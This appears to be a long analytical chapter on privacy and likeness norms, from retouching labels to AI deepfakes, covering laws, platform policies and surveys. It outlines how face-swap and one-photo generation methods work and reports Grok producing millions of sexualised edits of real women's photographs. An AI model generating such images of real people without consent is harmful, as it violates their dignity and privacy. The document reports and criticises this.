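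Pictures of different bodies may do more than labels. *Effects of exposure to bodies of different sizes* reports two randomised experiments with women aged 18 to 25. In the first, 90 women of normal weight spent 15 minutes on a memory task that used photographs of women. Some saw women of normal weight, and others saw the same women altered to look underweight or overweight. The second experiment repeated this with 96 women who were already unhappy with their bodies. In both, women who had seen the normal or heavier bodies were more satisfied with their own size than those who had seen the thin ones. The pictures had this effect without labels, even though the heavier bodies were retouched.

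Labels may have little harm to prevent. *Have You Taken the A4 Challenge?*, a paper about a Chinese social media trend that celebrated thinness, summarises two meta-analyses, which combine the results of many earlier studies. Christopher Ferguson's covered more than 200 studies and found an average correlation of 0.07 between media exposure and women's dissatisfaction with their bodies, so exposure accounted for about half of one percent of the differences in dissatisfaction between women. Among women who were already dissatisfied, the correlation was 0.26, so exposure accounted for about 7 percent.

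The second, by Heather Hausenblas and colleagues, combined experiments that measured people before and after they saw idealised pictures. Overall, dissatisfaction rose by a trivial 0.03 standard deviations, but it rose by 0.34 among people at risk of an eating disorder. If most viewers are barely affected, even a perfect label could do little for them. Vulnerable viewers most need the help, but they might also be the least likely to welcome a reminder about bodies.

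Knowing that a picture is retouched may not stop it from affecting people. In research for the Norwegian government, published in 2019, 15- to 20-year-olds knew that influencers and celebrities retouched their pictures and criticised the ideals, but admitted that the pictures affected them anyway. People can compare themselves with a picture before they think about how it was made, and knowing that the model is not quite real does not change what they admire.

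Gutreich describes two further objections. The first is that the label is weaker than the warnings on cigarette packets, which under international guidelines should cover at least 30 percent of the packet and preferably more than half. The Israeli label covers 7 percent of a colourful picture designed to draw attention elsewhere, and it discloses only that someone edited the picture, without mentioning any danger. The second is that allowing advertisers to slim models in pictures if they add a label may make the practice seem officially approved, while viewers would still learn that thinner is better.

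### Do labels change advertisers?

Labels could work even if they don't help viewers, because advertisers might stop retouching so that they don't have to use one. A notice covering 7 percent of a perfume advertisement spoils the picture and makes the brand look dishonest. Norwegian ministers relied partly on this argument, and conceded that they did not know what effect labels had on viewers.

Their best evidence came from Oslo. In March 2018 the city council decided to require a clear label on retouched advertisements on city property, such as bus shelters. The city wrote this rule into its contracts and did not renew those of companies that broke it. Labels remained rare, which the city attributed to advertisers no longer using retouched pictures there.

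Almost nobody printed a label in either Oslo or Israel, but the explanations were opposite. The difference is plausible, since Oslo owned the advertising space and could take it away, whereas no Israeli ministry accepted responsibility for the law. The explanation for Oslo, though, relies on what the city reported, and nobody seems to have compared the posters with the original photographs.

Voluntary pledges not to retouch bodies go further than labels but are enforced less. In 2009 Australia's government set up an advisory group on body image, which proposed a voluntary code asking media, fashion and advertising companies not to digitally alter people's bodies. Several years later retouching was still widespread, and the group's chair, Mia Freedman, called the code a failure and said a law was necessary.

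Quebec's charter of the same year asked signatories to promote a variety of body types and reject extreme thinness. About eighteen months later, a survey found that a third of respondents had heard of it and two-thirds wanted to sign. The charter succeeded as publicity, but these figures don't show whether magazines changed their pictures.

A company can profit from promising not to retouch if customers like the promise, but it can quietly drop it when fashions change, and its competitors don't have to make the same promise. This suggests that a label can influence advertisers when someone with power over them insists on it. The Oslo contracts are better evidence for that than any national law so far.

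### Labels on people who never existed

Juul (2026) reported in *Ulovligt på flere niveauer* that legitimate Danish businesses had begun to advertise with AI-generated people and invented customer stories, a method previously associated with foreign scammers. The Danish consumer council looked at three examples and judged all of them misleading.

The older laws fit these pictures badly because they apply when someone has changed a body, and a generated customer has no original body to change. As worded, Norway's rule would require a label if an advertiser edited out a real woman's pimple, but apparently not if the woman was entirely synthetic.

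The disappointing results for retouching labels are also a poor guide to labels on AI-made pictures. The EU has required these labels since 2 August 2026 to help people tell what is real (Skipperø, 2026, *Fra søndag må KI-innhold merkes*). A viewer may envy a model's waist even when she knows it is false, but she is much less likely to trust a customer's recommendation once she learns that the customer does not exist. To help people tell what is real, a label mainly has to be seen and understood, and the women in the eye-tracking experiment did at least look at the labels.

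The evidence on compliance applies more directly to AI-generated pictures. If most honest businesses label theirs, people may take an unlabelled fake for a photograph. Norway can ask an advertiser for the original file because the advertiser can be identified and has something to lose, unlike an anonymous person who posts a fake.

A label also does not help when a picture wrongs the person in it, as the nude composites of 1888 wronged the women whose faces they used.

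## AI-made likenesses since 2017

In the autumn of 2017, a Reddit user called "deepfakes" began posting videos in which software had put famous actresses' faces onto performers in pornographic films. In 1888, putting a stranger's head on a naked body in a photograph had taken a darkroom and manual skill. People soon used the name "deepfakes" for the videos themselves, and later for AI-made fakes of any kind.

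### From a Reddit forum to a federal law

The news site Motherboard reported on the videos in December 2017. A month later another Reddit user released FakeApp, a free program that let people swap faces without knowing how to code. They still needed a powerful graphics card, hours of computing time and hundreds of pictures of the victim, so most early victims were celebrities.

Companies wrote the first rules. In February 2018 Reddit closed the forum where people shared the fake sexual videos, and Twitter and Pornhub announced bans the same week. All three already prohibited posting real sexual pictures of people without their consent, and they extended that rule to fakes. In January 2020 Facebook banned AI-edited videos that would mislead viewers into thinking someone had said words they never said, with an exception for parody and satire.

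State legislatures began passing laws within two years of the first Reddit posts. In 2019 Virginia extended its law against sharing nude pictures to cover fake ones, Texas made it a crime to publish a deceptive video of a candidate shortly before an election, and California passed a law on each subject. The laws addressed elections as much as sex, although sexual fakes were far more common. Goodyear's *Dignity and Deepfakes* cites a finding that 90 to 95 percent of the deepfakes tracked between 2018 and 2021 were nonconsensual pornography.

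Making a convincing fake still took skill until 2022, when companies publicly released image generators that turned a typed description into a picture. The most important release for likenesses was Stable Diffusion, in August 2022, because Stability AI let anyone download the model. Users could run it on their own computers, remove its safety filter and train it further. About five years passed between the first face swaps and the first easy tools, compared with nearly fifty between the daguerreotype and the Kodak.

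In January 2024 sexual deepfakes of Taylor Swift spread on X, and one post drew about 47 million views before the company removed it. By then schoolchildren were making such pictures of their classmates. A classmate of one Texas girl used an app to turn her ordinary photographs into nudes. The girl's mother struggled for months to get the pictures taken down, then took the case to Senator Ted Cruz. Cruz and Senator Amy Klobuchar sponsored the TAKE IT DOWN Act. The House of Representatives passed it by 409 votes to 2, and President Trump signed it on 19 May 2025.

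The US Take It Down Act makes it a crime to knowingly publish intimate images of someone without consent, including AI-made ones. It also requires platforms to remove such images within 48 hours of a victim's notice and to make reasonable efforts to find identical copies. The criminal part applied at once, but platforms had a year to prepare, until 19 May 2026.

| Date | Rule | What it left out |
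|---|---|---|
| February 2018 | Reddit, Twitter and Pornhub ban face-swapped pornography | Other kinds of fake, and every other website |
| July 2019 | Virginia makes it a crime to share fake nudes in order to coerce, harass or intimidate | Making a fake, or sharing one without such a motive |
| September 2019 | Texas bans deceptive videos of candidates in the 30 days before an election | The rest of the year, and everyone who is not a candidate |
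| January 2020 | Facebook bans misleading AI-edited video of people speaking | Crude edits made without AI |
| May 2025 | TAKE IT DOWN Act | Any fake that is not an intimate image |

### How a model depicts someone from one photograph

The face-swapping programs of 2017 used two kinds of neural network: an encoder, which reduces a picture of a face to a short list of numbers, and a decoder, which rebuilds the face from them. To put an actress's face on a performer in a video, the programmer trains one encoder on pictures of both people and a separate decoder for each person. Because the encoder has to work for both faces, its numbers come to describe things any face can share, such as expression, head angle and lighting. Each decoder learns the features of one face. The program then runs each frame of the performer through the encoder and the actress's decoder, which draws her face with the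 performer's expression. Each decoder needed many pictures to learn from, which protected people who were not famous.

Image generators such as Stable Diffusion are trained on captioned pictures to which a program has added random speckle, and the model learns to remove it. To make a new picture, the model starts from pure speckle and removes a little at a time, guided by the user's description. It can draw a film star by name because its training set contained many captioned photographs of her. It hasn't learned what an unknown woman looks like, so the user has to supply a photograph of her face.

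In 2022, Google researchers introduced DreamBooth, a method for teaching an image-generating model to depict a particular person from three to five pictures. They trained the model a little further until it connected a rarely used word with that person. A user could then include the word in any description to generate new pictures of the person.

Newer methods need one picture and no further training. A face-recognition network turns the photograph into a list of numbers, often 512 of them. Engineers have trained this network to give nearly the same list for two photographs of the same woman, even if she has aged or changed her hair, and a very different list for a stranger. A second network feeds the list to the image generator alongside the written description, and the generator draws a face that fits both. InstantID, which a Chinese team released in January 2024, works this way.

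Editing tools can be simpler still, keeping the face in a photograph and redrawing the rest according to the user's instruction. The model has no information about the body under the clothes, so it draws a plausible one from patterns in pictures of other people.

### What the older rules miss

Suppose someone finds the photograph of the woman on the beach and uses an AI model to make a nude image of her from it. Rules about taking pictures do not apply, because her friend took the photograph and she was happy to pose. Even if a ban like Asbury Park's had kept Kodaks off the beach, the model could have worked from any other photograph of her.

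Rules about publishing, such as Section 22 of the German law, cover more, but only once someone shares the fake with another person. New York's 1903 law covers only advertising and trade. Copyright in the original photo belongs to the friend who took it.

The American privacy torts fit badly for another reason. Public disclosure covers true private facts, and an invented body reveals none. A false light claim requires giving the public a false impression, so a maker who labels the picture "fake" has a defence, even though the label would hardly make the woman shown feel better. Appropriation fits best because it covers using someone's face without consent, whether or not anyone believes the picture, but many states limit it to commercial uses.

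Even Nissenbaum's contextual integrity needs some adjustment. Her five parameters describe information passing from a sender to a recipient, but here the sensitive part of the picture did not come from anyone. The parameter that Anupam Datta wanted to add, how the recipient uses the information, deals with this better, because the woman shared her photograph for people to look at and somebody used it to make another picture.

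### Sora: permission for the living, complaints for the dead

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, released a video app called Sora on 30 September 2025, at first by invitation in the United States and Canada. Users typed a description and received a short video with sound, which they could post in a feed like TikTok's.

The app began with a consent rule for living people that was stricter than most laws. To appear in videos, a user recorded a short clip of their own face and voice, which OpenAI called a cameo. The user then chose who could use it: nobody else, people they approved, mutual followers, or everyone. They could later withdraw permission and delete any video that included them. Within days, OpenAI also let users restrict how their cameos were used, for example by keeping them out of political videos.

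The rule did not always work. The actor Bryan Cranston found that people had generated his voice and likeness without his consent. On 20 October he and OpenAI issued a joint statement with the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and several talent agencies, in which OpenAI expressed regret and said it had strengthened its safeguards.

OpenAI had no such rule for the dead. At launch, anyone could generate videos of "historical figures", and users made some of Martin Luther King Jr. that his family found disrespectful. Zelda Williams, daughter of the comedian Robin Williams, publicly asked people to stop sending her AI videos of her father. On 16 October OpenAI paused videos of King at his estate's request. It said there were strong free speech interests in depicting historical figures, but that public figures and their families should ultimately control how their likeness is used. Representatives of other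 dead people could also ask OpenAI to exclude those people's likenesses.

So living people had to opt in, but dead people could be depicted until someone opted them out. This favours people with organised estates. King's estate has managed his image for decades, but a local teacher who died last year probably has no representative who would know whom to contact. The policy also leaves open who counts as historical. German law gives every family control for ten years after a relative's death, whether or not the person was famous, and California lets heirs control commercial uses for 70 years.

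All these changes happened within three weeks. No court or legislature ordered them, and OpenAI could have reversed them as quickly.

### Grok: millions of pictures in eleven days

Sora's users had to record themselves before others could depict them, but Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI built into X, needed only a photograph that someone had posted. In late December 2025, X added a button for editing any image on the site with Grok. Users began asking Grok to put women in bikinis or transparent underwear, often in replies to a woman's own post, where she and her followers could see the result.

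In January 2026 the *New York Times* reported that Grok had posted 4.4 million images in nine days, and estimated that at least 41 percent, about 1.8 million, were sexualised images of women. The same month, the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that about 3 million of the 4.6 million images Grok had produced over eleven days, roughly 65 percent, were sexualised, and that about 23,000 of those appeared to show children. It based these estimates on a random sample of 20,000 images.

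The second figure is higher partly because it includes men and children. Neither is a count of victims. The campaign group did not review users' prompts, so its total mixes edits of real women's photographs with pictures of invented people and pictures that users requested of themselves. Even if only a tenth of the 3 million were unwanted edits of real people, that would be 300,000 pictures in eleven days.

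Officials reacted unusually fast:

- On 9 January X limited some of Grok's image tools to paying subscribers. The British prime minister's office called this insulting to victims, since it turned an abusive feature into a paid one.
- On 10 and 11 January Indonesia and then Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok.
- On 12 January the British regulator Ofcom opened an investigation under the Online Safety Act.
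- On 14 January California's attorney general opened another. The same day X said it would stop all users, paying or not, from editing pictures of real people into revealing clothing.
- On 26 January the European Commission opened formal proceedings under the EU's law on large online platforms.

The new American law was little help. Its requirement that platforms remove images within 48 hours would not take effect for another four months. Many of the pictures would have fallen outside it anyway, because the act's definition of an intimate image requires nudity or sexual activity, and a picture of a woman in a bikini shows neither. Legislators had written the definition with stolen photographs in mind. A fake picture of a colleague in a bikini shows no more skin than a holiday photo, but it wrongs her because it was made without her agreement.

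X's rule of 14 January was broader than the statute because it covered bikinis. The company adopted it only after two countries had blocked the service and several authorities had threatened or begun action.

### The law in late 2026

American law still has no general federal rule on likenesses. The nearest candidate is the NO FAKES (Nurture Originals, Foster Art, and Keep Entertainment Safe) bill, which would create a federal intellectual property right in a person's voice and likeness (McDermott, *Senate Judiciary Moves NO FAKES Act One Step Closer to Passage*, 2026). Platforms would have to remove deepfakes that the person shown had not licensed, according to Roll Call's *AI deepfakes bill advanced by Senate Judiciary Committee* (2026).

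The bill's supporters first presented it as protection for performers, and its name still reflects this. By 2026 one of its sponsors, Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, was also promising to protect "students and everyday Americans", in a statement printed in Ripon Advance's *Senate Judiciary Committee passes Blackburn's bipartisan NO FAKES Act* (2026). The Senate Judiciary Committee approved the bill unanimously on 18 June 2026. A few members raised free speech concerns but thought they could settle them before a full vote, according to Law360's *Bill For AI Deepfake Reporting System Clears Senate Panel*.

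On 30 September Cruz, a sponsor of the TAKE IT DOWN Act, single-handedly blocked Blackburn's bill on the Senate floor. Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026) describes a long-running rift between the two over how to regulate AI.

Meanwhile, most of the law comes from the states. By mid-2025, 47 of them had passed at least one law on deepfakes, according to Ballotpedia, though many cover only sexual images or elections. Tennessee's 2024 ELVIS Act goes further, protecting everyone's voice as well as their picture. It also lets people sue the makers of software whose main purpose is to produce unauthorised likenesses. That would cover an app for making fake nudes of classmates but probably not a general image model, a limit similar to that of the German rule on destroying plates.

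New York passed two laws in December 2025. One requires advertisers to disclose when a performer is synthetic, including the invented customers that Norway's retouching rule does not cover. The other requires companies to get consent from heirs before using a dead performer's digital replica commercially.

**Denmark** has chosen a broader rule. In June 2025 the three governing parties and six others agreed to protect everyone against realistic digital imitations of their personal characteristics, such as face and voice, according to Kulturministeriet, the Danish culture ministry. The agreement places this protection in the copyright act, along with a separate one for artists' performances. Under a 2025 draft in the records of Folketinget, the Danish parliament, the general protection would cover foreigners everywhere, while the artists' protection would be limited to citizens and residents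 of the European Economic Area. Protection would last 50 years after death.

The Danish bill has been delayed. The first draft was due to take effect on 31 March 2026 and a later one on 1 July. The European Commission, which reviews such national rules before they become law, issued its opinion in February, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Denmark* (2026). The culture minister, Zenia Stampe, introduced the bill on 8 October and hoped it would take effect at the new year, B.T.'s *Kulturminister vil forbyde at dele AI-kopier af personer* (2026) reported. The bill would forbid people from sharing an imitation without consent, but not from making one and keeping it.

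Satire will remain legal under the Danish bill, but this exception has caused the most trouble. Euronews' *Denmark introduces bill to protect people's faces and voices from deepfakes* (2026) explains that satire, parody and political criticism lose their protection if they amount to misinformation that seriously endangers others. The Danish think tank Justitia had objected that Danish law does not clearly define misinformation. Stampe admits that it will be hard to tell which satire is protected and wants courts to decide. Someone once turned a picture from her profile into a video of her speaking, and she told B.T. that a note saying "satire" at the end did not make it feel less intrusive.

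**The EU's AI Act** deals with deception and leaves consent to other laws. Since 2 August 2026 it has required anyone who uses AI professionally to publish a deepfake to disclose that the content is artificial. For an obviously artistic or satirical work, a discreet notice is enough. Providers of AI generators must also mark their output in a form that software can detect. Breaches can lead to fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover.

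The act does not apply to people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes. A teenager who makes a fake nude of a classmate therefore does not have to label it under the act, although a perfume company must disclose that its model is AI-generated.

### What people accept

In November 2025 the office that advises British police chiefs on science published a survey of 1,700 people. Thirteen percent saw nothing wrong with creating and sharing sexual deepfakes of someone without consent, and another 12 percent felt neutral about it. Three in four people objected, only eight years after the technique appeared, though headlines stressed the one in four who did not.

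The American child-protection group Thorn surveyed 1,200 people aged 13 to 20 for a report published in March 2025. Of those surveyed, 84 percent said that deepfake nudes harm the person shown, and one in eight knew somebody who had been a target.

*"Violation of my body"* (Brigham and colleagues, 2024) asked 315 Americans about hypothetical deepfakes of themselves. They strongly opposed anyone making one without their consent, and opposed sharing it even more, especially if it was sexual. Some were more tolerant of people who sought out such deepfakes. If that is typical, people disapprove less of the audience than of makers and sharers, although many people make deepfakes because there is an audience for them.

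The largest study, by Umbach and colleagues in 2024, surveyed more than 16,000 people in ten countries. Respondents generally considered sexual deepfakes harmful, even where few had heard of them. About 2.2 percent said they had been victims, and 1.8 percent said they had made, shared or threatened to share one. Respondents in countries with laws against these acts also reported committing them.

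For *Deepfake Privacy* (2021), Kugler and Pace asked a representative sample of American adults about fake videos, some labelled as fictional. A label made non-sexual videos seem much less wrong but made little difference to how wrong people thought pornographic ones were. People therefore appear to object to sexual fakes because the person shown did not consent, and to most other fakes because they deceive viewers. Requiring labels would address only the deception.

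All these surveys asked people for their own opinions, but Bicchieri's definition of a norm also requires expectations about other people, which the researchers mostly did not measure. Users' mild disapproval may not stop anybody if they think everyone else finds the pictures funny, as the landlords who misjudged one another show. Respondents also face no consequences for their answers, and they probably understate what they have done themselves.

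### The Kodak comparison

Goodyear (2026), in *Kodak to Deepfakes*, argues that Americans faced a similar problem when the portable camera let anyone copy a person's likeness and the mass press spread the copies. AI and the internet now do the same on a larger scale. Goodyear concludes from Warren and Brandeis's 1890 article that the law has to address the spread of a likeness as well as its creation, and compensate people for harm to their dignity as well as lost income.

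The comparison is helpful but simplifies the history, because the right that Warren and Brandeis proposed did almost nothing to restrain "Kodak fiends", the amateurs who photographed people without permission.

The main difference, as Goodyear himself points out, is that a photograph can mislead but records something that happened and that the person at least chose to do, while a deepfake removes even that choice. The composites of 1888 are therefore a closer precedent for deepfakes than the beach snapshot.

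His examples show how varied the harm can be. An educator in Baltimore nearly lost their job and received death threats over a fake recording of racist remarks. Taylor Swift felt obliged to state her political views after a deepfake showed her endorsing Trump. The TAKE IT DOWN Act covers neither case.

### Dignity without ownership?

Goodyear wants to use the right of publicity against such fakes because Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act does not protect platforms from intellectual property claims. It does protect them from most lawsuits over what their users post, so a victim generally cannot sue a platform for libel or false light. A copyright owner can make a platform choose between removing a file and risking a lawsuit, but few victims own the copyright in pictures of themselves.

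Section 230 doesn't protect platforms from intellectual property claims, so if the right of publicity counts as intellectual property, Section 230 would not stop any victim from suing a platform over it. Courts disagree on whether it counts. In 2007 the federal appeals court for the western states held that the exception covers only federal intellectual property, which excludes a right created by state law. In 2021 the appeals court in Philadelphia held that state intellectual property law can count too. It let the newsreader Karen Hepp's claim against Facebook proceed over a dating-service advertisement that used a security-camera picture of her in a shop.

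Second, Goodyear would stop requiring a commercial use. A claim usually requires that the defendant used the person's identity for the defendant's own advantage, without consent, and caused an injury. Many states take "advantage" to mean money. Goodyear would define it more broadly, as California's courts do, to include revenge or sexual gratification. Otherwise the right mainly protects the rich and famous, whose likenesses have commercial value.

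Jennifer Rothman, a law professor whose book *The Right of Publicity* appeared in 2018, agrees with much of this. Goodyear lists her among the scholars who want to restore the right's concern for dignity. But she warns about the other half of his plan, because once a likeness is property that its owner can transfer, someone else can end up owning it. A young singer might sign away control of her voice to a record label for a first contract, and creditors or a divorcing spouse might claim a share. People could then need permission to use their own likenesses.

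Digital replicas make it more dangerous to sign away rights to one's likeness. A baseball player who signed a bad contract in 1953 lost control of some photographs, but a performer who signs one now could let a company make new performances in their voice for years. The 2025 version of the NO FAKES bill partly addressed this danger. It did not let living people sell the right to control their digital replicas outright, and it limited licences to ten years, or five for minors. Heirs could still inherit the right and license it.

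Denmark has had the same argument. Bernt Hugenholtz, a copyright scholar, called the Danish plan the right idea in the wrong legal framework. The objection in a question to the minister, in Folketinget's *Kulturudvalget (KUU) Alm. del* (2025), was that copyright exists to help people share and sell creative work through licences, while the plan aims to stop people from sharing.

Goodyear relies on treating a likeness as property to get past Section 230, while Rothman objects to the other consequences of that label. A court must accept all of those consequences or reject the label, but a legislature does not face that choice. In the TAKE IT DOWN Act, Congress required platforms to remove intimate images without making anyone's body property, and it could write a similar duty for other harmful fakes. Rothman's position is therefore more persuasive as a guide to new legislation, while Goodyear's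 is a reasonable way for victims to use existing law.

Some scholars reject the shift toward basing likeness rights on dignity. Sarah Howes wrote of the right of publicity in 2019, "It is not about hurt feelings and it should be about economics." In a reply to Rothman the same year, Stacey Dogan wrote that a right based on privacy might have become as troublesome as the one based on property.

### Free speech

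Goodyear would drop the commercial-use requirement, which has protected newspapers and other speakers since New York's law of 1903. If revenge and amusement count as advantages, nearly every use of a face would meet the test, and courts would have only the First Amendment to separate satire from abuse. Judge Parker feared something like this when he ruled against Roberson.

American judges protect a good deal of false speech. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Supreme Court struck down a law against lying about having received military medals. In 2024, the maker of a parody video of Kamala Harris sued over a California law on election deepfakes. A federal judge blocked most of the law that year and struck it down in 2025.

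Goodyear accepts that deepfakes of politicians will often be lawful. He thinks the right of publicity handles them better than the TAKE IT DOWN Act does, because courts already weigh that right against free speech, and because a takedown system modelled on copyright would let people contest the removal of pictures they posted, which the act does not. The act also protects platforms that remove lawful material in good faith, so a cautious company has a strong reason to delete a picture before checking whether it is lawful. Trump told Congress in March 2025 that he would use the law himself because, he said, nobody was treated worse online.

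But courts use at least five tests to balance publicity rights against speech, and a moderator with thousands of complaints cannot apply them to each one. A platform that risks a lawsuit for leaving a picture up, and very little for taking it down, will probably behave much the same under Goodyear's scheme as under the act.

The objection carries little weight for sexual deepfakes of private people, which add nothing to public debate, but it is much harder to dismiss for political ones. In 2023 Ron DeSantis's presidential campaign published apparently AI-made pictures of Trump hugging and kissing Anthony Fauci, the government's leading adviser on Covid-19. Trump had never agreed to them, and some viewers may have taken them for photographs. The pictures were also one candidate's comment on another's record in office, and cartoonists have made such comments without their subjects' consent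 for centuries.

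## How long the norms took, and why

Reddit, Twitter and Pornhub banned face-swapped pornography about two months after the first news report on it, and Virginia had a law within two years. In most of the older cases, a law took more than a decade. The table gives six dates for each of the seven cases. Figures in brackets are years from the date when ordinary people could use the technique, and a minus sign means the response came before that date.

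| Case | Technique existed | Ordinary use | First complaint | First written rule | First binding law | Wide acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snapshots of strangers, US | 1839 | 1888 | 1889 (+1) | 1891, Asbury Park (+3) | None for public places | No clear date |
| Faces in advertisements, US | 1839 | 1888 | 1890 (+2) | None before the law | 1899, California (+11); 1903, New York (+15) | 1902, public outcry (+14); 1964, law in 31 states (+76) |
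| Published likenesses, Germany | 1839 | 1888 | 1896 (+8) | None before the law | 1876, commissioned portraits (−12); 1907, all likenesses (+19) | No clear date |
| Photocopied articles, US | 1938 | 1959 | 1957 (−2) | 1935 (−24) | 1973, court ruling (+14); 1976, statute (+17) | No clear date |
| Edited news photographs, US | Early 1980s | 1990 | 1984 (−6) | 1990 (0) | None | By 2014, within the profession (+24) |
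| Retouched bodies in advertising | Early 1980s | 1990 | By 2009 (+19) | 2009, Quebec (+19) | 2012, Israel (+22) | Not so far |
| AI-made likenesses | 2017 | 2022 | 2017 (−5) | 2018 (−4) | 2019, Virginia (−3) | Not so far |

Some of these dates are debatable. All three camera cases start from 1888, even though the picture on the flour posters came from a studio, not a Kodak, because halftone printing made photographs cheap to publish at about the time the Kodak made them easy to take. The AI row starts from 2022 because earlier face-swapping programs needed a powerful graphics card and hours of computing. The date for complaints about retouched bodies is almost certainly too late, since somebody must have objected before Quebec wrote its charter.

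The argument for a right to privacy came 2 years after the Kodak, New York's statute came after 15 years, Georgia's ruling after 17 and Germany's law after 19. The US Copyright Act came 17 years after the office copier. The laws and the ruling thus all took between 15 and 19 years, a surprisingly narrow range that may be a coincidence. Private organisations moved faster than governments. Asbury Park banned Kodaks two years after the first complaints, and press photographers wrote their rule six years after a magazine article about the moved pyramids.

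The largest gap, 62 years, is within a single row, between the outcry over Abigail Roberson's defeat and the law's acceptance in 31 states.

### Five explanations

Press photographers wrote their rule in the year Photoshop went on sale, and theirs is the only case with good evidence that nearly everyone concerned agrees with the rule. They had associations, contests, and employers who could dismiss people, while Roberson had no organisation behind her. This suggests that norms form quickly where an organised group can write a rule and enforce it. But publishers and scholars were organised enough to negotiate a copying agreement in 1935, and it stopped working once people could copy without a librarian.

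Roberson did have public sympathy. New York passed a law in the first legislative session after she lost her case, and more than a century later a Texas schoolgirl's case led to the TAKE IT DOWN Act. Sympathy was not enough for the women whose heads an amateur photographer put on naked bodies in 1888. Their case led to an arrest but apparently no rule. Roberson's lawsuit gave the public a known victim and a ruling to be angry about, and the 1888 case seems to have had neither.

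Rules also come quickly when a harm fits an existing wrong. The three websites could act at once in 2018 partly because they already banned real sexual pictures posted without consent. Photocopying counts against this explanation. Copyright was centuries old, yet the Court of Claims did not settle the libraries' case until 1973, and then only by four votes to three. The case was hard because photocopying also resembled copying a passage by hand, which people were allowed to do, so each side had an old practice to cite.

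A rule is easier to enforce when there are few users or few places where somebody can stop them. Librarians could apply the 1935 agreement at their own counters, and Oslo could refuse to renew an advertising contract. Israel's advertisers were also fairly easy to identify, but no ministry took charge, so hardly any labels appeared.

Newspapers were easy to identify too, and Warren and Brandeis wanted to restrain them most. Kalven found it ironic that the part of privacy law that flourished was the appropriation claim, which mostly caught advertisers. Newspapers could appeal to freedom of the press, which helped advertisers much less.

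Money helped some norms form and held others back. Publishers who hoped for fees set up an office to collect them, and two chewing-gum companies fought the case that created the right of publicity. But editors paid double for pictures of famous people taken unawares, so they had a reason to resist any rule against such pictures. Money did not decide how quickly the norms formed, because Congress protected teenagers whose faces have no market value without first passing the NO FAKES bill, which performers wanted.

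None of the five explanations fits every row. A public case with a sympathetic victim seems to best predict when a legislature will act. Whether people then obey the law depends more on whether someone has a point of control and is willing to use it.

### Ogburn's cultural lag

In the early 1920s the sociologist William Ogburn gave a general account of such delays. He argued that material culture (tools, machines and physical conditions) usually changes before adaptive culture (the laws and customs with which people adjust to it). He called the period of poor adjustment in between "cultural lag" and thought historians could measure it by dating both changes.

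Ogburn's main example was industrial accidents in the United States. When tools were simple and accidents few, it was reasonable to make an injured worker prove that the employer had been negligent. Factories and railways made accidents common, but employers could still avoid paying if the worker had accepted the ordinary risks of the job, had been careless, or had been hurt by a fellow worker's negligence. Ogburn thought automatic compensation was needed from some time between 1850 and 1870, but it was not generally adopted until about 1915, a lag of roughly half a century.

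Compensation laws spread fast once they started. Five states had them in force at the beginning of 1912, and forty-two did ten years later. The right of privacy spread much more slowly, which may be partly explained by one reason Ogburn gave for lags, that a change is slow when only one group feels the need for it but the whole society has to make it. Industrial workers were a large group and were often injured, while few people expected to find their faces on a bag of flour. Legislatures could also pass compensation laws whenever they met, whereas most courts had to wait for somebody to sue over a picture.

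The theory fits New York, Germany and the American copyright statute reasonably well, but it fits less well where the rule came first. Libraries had an agreement on copying three years before anyone made a xerographic copy, and websites banned sexual deepfakes four years before they became easy to make. Ogburn accepted that people could adapt in advance, but thought this took a great deal of foresight. Neither example required that much, because people stretched rules they had written for an older technique to cover a newer one.

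It is also hard to choose when a lag starts. Ogburn had to decide when compensation laws *should* have arrived, and he admitted that such questions are often matters of opinion. Someone who says that American law lags behind the camera assumes that people ought to be able to stop strangers from photographing them in the street, but many Americans would say they are content with the law as it is. *Theoretical inertia in American sociology* describes how critics attacked Ogburn's concept as subjective, and suggests that it survived because it let social scientists take sides while appearing impartial.

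### Collingridge's dilemma

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, was more interested in whether a response to a technology could still work than in how long it took. In a 1980 book he described the "dilemma of control". Early on, people can control a technology but do not know enough about its harms to justify doing so. Later they know the harms, but by then control is "costly and slow", as Genus and Stirling quote him in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*. According to *Social Control of Technological Risks*, this is partly because groups with an interest in keeping the technology have by then formed around it and obstruct control.

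By 1966 American government offices had about 55,000 photocopiers, and by the time publishers reached court, libraries and researchers depended on cheap copies. Similarly, California's 1899 portrait law required consent for pictures that newspapers were already printing every day, and the state repealed it.

New York's statute is the best evidence that late regulation can work. It succeeded because it regulated one use of pictures and not cameras themselves. Advertisers could comply by getting a signature. Collingridge was mainly concerned with controlling a technology itself, which is much harder. When the Soviet government tried to control photocopiers, it needed locked rooms and registers.

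Collingridge was also less pessimistic about foresight than people who cite his dilemma often suppose. Genus and Stirling point out that he thought knowledge of similar past decisions could be enough to avoid big mistakes, even when nobody yet understands the new technology in detail. For example, legislators in 2017 could have learned something from the fake nudes of 1888.

Collingridge advised keeping options open and preferring decisions that people can correct later. AI companies have made some decisions that are easier to correct than others. X could restrict Grok's picture editing within weeks because the program ran on X's computers, but Stability AI cannot recall the copies of Stable Diffusion that people have downloaded since August 2022.

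### Orben's cycle of panics

Some complaints fade without producing a rule. *The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics* (Orben, 2020) describes how the American paediatrician Mary Preston studied hundreds of children in 1941 and concluded that more than half were severely addicted to crime dramas on radio and film. Hardly anyone worries about radio now, and many parents would be glad if their children listened to a radio play instead of using their phones.

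Orben, a psychologist, describes four stages:

1. The public becomes alarmed about a new technology, usually on behalf of children.
2. Politicians take up the alarm and ask scientists for answers.
3. Scientists start almost from scratch, because they have no theory that carries over from the last technology.
4. Before they have finished, a newer technology attracts the worry and the cycle restarts.

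The debate over retouched images of bodies fits this pattern best. People worried about teenage girls, the research results were weak and mixed, and legislators acted before anyone knew whether labelling the images helped. But the debate did not end when the next technology arrived, and Norway was still extending its rules in 2022.

The photocopier only partly fits the pattern. *Photocopiers Terrified the Publishing World* (Anslow, 2023) quotes a widely printed 1963 article warning that the machines would be "poison for writers". The article described a Texas professor who made his own anthologies for students. Anslow says the internet has since made those fears look quaint, but they helped shape the 1976 classroom guidelines, which told teachers not to compile copies into anthologies.

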